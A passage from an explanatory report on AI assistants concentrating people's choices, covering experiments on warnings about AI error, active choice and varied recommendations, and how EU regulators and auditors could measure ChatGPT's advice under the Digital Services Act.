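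### Warnings about error

Adding a warning takes much less effort than adding a second judge. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments in which people played doctors. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease in imaginary patients by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mixture of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

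The table gives the share of samples with that mixture that participants got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
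| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but the AI was never on | 4% | 6% |

The task had only two possible answers, so these error rates are also the rates at which people followed wrong advice. In the third experiment, compared with the group that never had the AI, wrong suggestions raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points without a warning and 28 points with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same warning had nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the e-book experiment, labelling books as sponsored and warning readers in advance reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly.

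Vicente and Matute conclude from their third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was turned off. At that point, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped. In the first experiment, students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made fewer errors than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, but that difference may also be due to chance.

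At the end, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other students did. They had trouble recognising when it was wrong, although they could have checked its answers against the picture. Berger and colleagues found that people had similar trouble telling good advice from bad.

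A general warning can lower people's reliance on an AI, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. The warning did no harm in the first experiment with the tissue task, where students classified the other samples equally well with or without it. But someone who can't check an answer may reject good advice along with the bad.

Relying less on the assistant can still help the group. In the earlier example of 10,000 people whose own errors correlate at 0.2, a warning that lowered everyone's weight on the assistant from 0.8 to 0.6 would make the group more accurate but each person slightly less accurate.

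### Active choice and several options

Another remedy is to remove the preselected option and make people choose, which researchers call *active choice*. In the large replication of the organ-donation experiment, active choice changed the share of donors by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the default it replaced. It requires some effort from everyone, and people with no view may choose carelessly.

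Researchers don't seem to have tested active choice directly with AI assistants. The nearest result is from Montero-Porras and colleagues, who found that the default in two games affected AI agents least when the accompanying sentence told them to select whatever they preferred.

An assistant could encourage active choice by asking about a buyer's priorities before it names a phone. In the product audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a clarifying question in 82% of the ChatGPT answers that named a product, 94% of those from Gemini and 97% of AI Overviews. But the question came in the same answer as the product, so users saw a suggestion before they had any reason to think about what they wanted. Asking first would add an exchange, and some users would probably give up or switch to an assistant that answers at once.

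Assistants can also offer several options instead of one. In the same audit, 71% of ChatGPT's answers, 65% of Gemini's and 44% of AI Overviews grouped products by category. If an assistant suggests phone A for battery life, phone B for its camera and phone C for its size, buyers have to choose using what they know about their own needs, and the sales figures reflect those needs.

A list does much less good if the assistant still argues for one item on it. Suppose half of all buyers ask an assistant, it favours phone A in 70% of its answers, and phones work like the e-books, where promotion added 41 percentage points and a neutral first place added 7. Promoting phone A would then shift about 14% of the market towards it, and listing it first without promoting it would shift about 2.5%. These figures leave out buyers whom the assistant steers towards other phones. They suggest that toning down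 the praise for a favourite would do more than making the list longer.

A neutral list hurts people who would have been better off with a clear recommendation. If phone A is better for nearly everyone, some buyers given a neutral list will choose a worse phone.

### Giving different people different answers

An assistant could also vary its suggestions deliberately. Suppose 1,000 buyers all follow an assistant that has to recommend one of two phones, and that its confidence in phone A is accurate. If it recommends phone A to everyone, either nobody or all 1,000 buyers get the worse phone. If it recommends each phone to half of them, 500 always do:

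| Confidence that phone A is better | Average number with the worse phone, if everyone gets A | Number with the worse phone, if half get each | Chance that all 1,000 get the worse phone, if everyone gets A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 450 | 500 | 45% |
| 70% | 300 | 500 | 30% |
| 90% | 100 | 500 | 10% |

Suppose an assistant is advising 1,000 buyers on two phones and is 55% confident that one is better. Recommending each phone to half the buyers gives 50 more people the worse phone on average than recommending the same one to everyone, but it removes a 45% chance that all of them get the worse phone. At 90% confidence, splitting the buyers gives 400 more people the worse phone and removes a 10% chance that everyone gets it. Splitting therefore makes sense when the options are nearly tied, or when a thousand failures at once would do far more damage than the same failures spread out. When the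 assistant has good reason to prefer one answer, as with the safe dose of a common medicine, varying the answer gives some users worse advice.

Recommending a neglected option to a few people can produce evidence about it with little overall harm. If the assistant is 90% confident that phone A is better but recommends phone B to ten of 1,000 buyers, about eight more people on average get the worse phone than if it had recommended A to everyone. The ten buyers find out what phone B is like, and their experience could correct the advice given to everyone who asks later. However, they asked for the best phone and take on this risk without knowing it. Medical trials that assign treatments at random normally ask patients for consent.

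Giving users different answers can leave everyone as well off or better if two phones really are equally good, or if buyers would get in each other's way, as the drivers on road A did. Personalised answers also differ between users for a good reason, although personalised agents tended to narrow each person's choices. The learning model by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests a similar remedy on a larger scale, with separate AIs that each learn from one community instead of a single AI that learns from everyone.

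Assistants already vary in how they answer the same question, but by accident. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the same question three times, some answers called a product the best and others didn't in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the assistant. This spreads out buyers' choices a little, but a buyer who asks once can't tell whether the answer was typical.

### What European regulators could find out

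Users see only their own answers, so they can't tell how concentrated an assistant's advice is. Regulators may soon be able to find out more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. The threshold is an average of 45 million users a month in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service and its algorithms, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public security, and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also pay for annual independent audits, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

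The Commission's list doesn't mention concentrated advice, but some of the risks on it could cover it. If a chatbot steers voters with many views towards two parties, as the Dutch data protection authority found, that is plausibly a risk to elections. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the duties cover risks to consumers who shop online.

OpenAI could use its records to fill in much of the earlier formula for how far an assistant moves a whole population. The records should show how many people in the EU ask about phones in a given month and how often the answers favour each phone. Finding the effect of the suggestion is harder, because it requires knowing what people would have chosen without it. OpenAI could estimate this effect by withholding the recommendation from a random group of users and comparing their later clicks or purchases with those of other users.

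Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and that other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the rules for vetted researchers to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements in ChatGPT, which should help researchers separate paid suggestions from ordinary ones. The most useful records are private conversations, however, so researchers would probably need summary figures instead of the texts.

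It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission treats it as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web (Xinhua, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements*, 2026), but ChatGPT often answers without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

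The brand lists that Malthouse and colleagues collected with web search turned off were far more uniform than the product suggestions in the audit of assistants that could search. The two studies counted different things, but ChatGPT's answers may vary least when it doesn't search the web, which is also when the duties may not apply.

Auditors also have to choose where to ask their questions. The interfaces that companies provide for software developers are easy to use, because a researcher can choose the model and send thousands of requests automatically. To test whether these interfaces give the same results as the consumer service, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT and Gemini through the consumer website, then through the developer interface a fraction of a second later. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of their displayed websites for ChatGPT and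 14.8% for Gemini.

Ordinary variation between answers can't explain all of this difference. When the researchers repeated a question on the consumer website, usually hours later, the overlap was 26% for ChatGPT and 30% for Gemini. The developer interface seems to be a different system in practice, even when it runs a similar model. The logged-out ChatGPT website didn't show which model it used, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the models were the same. An audit through the developer interface could therefore find strong concentration that consumers never encounter, or miss concentration that they do.

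Testing the consumer website is slower, and auditors need many repetitions to measure how concentrated the answers to any one question are. If ChatGPT recommends phone A in 70% of its answers, an auditor who asks three times will typically misjudge that share by about 26 percentage points, and one who asks 100 times by about 5. Auditors need a new set of repetitions for each kind of question, country and model update, while OpenAI could count the answers ChatGPT has already given.
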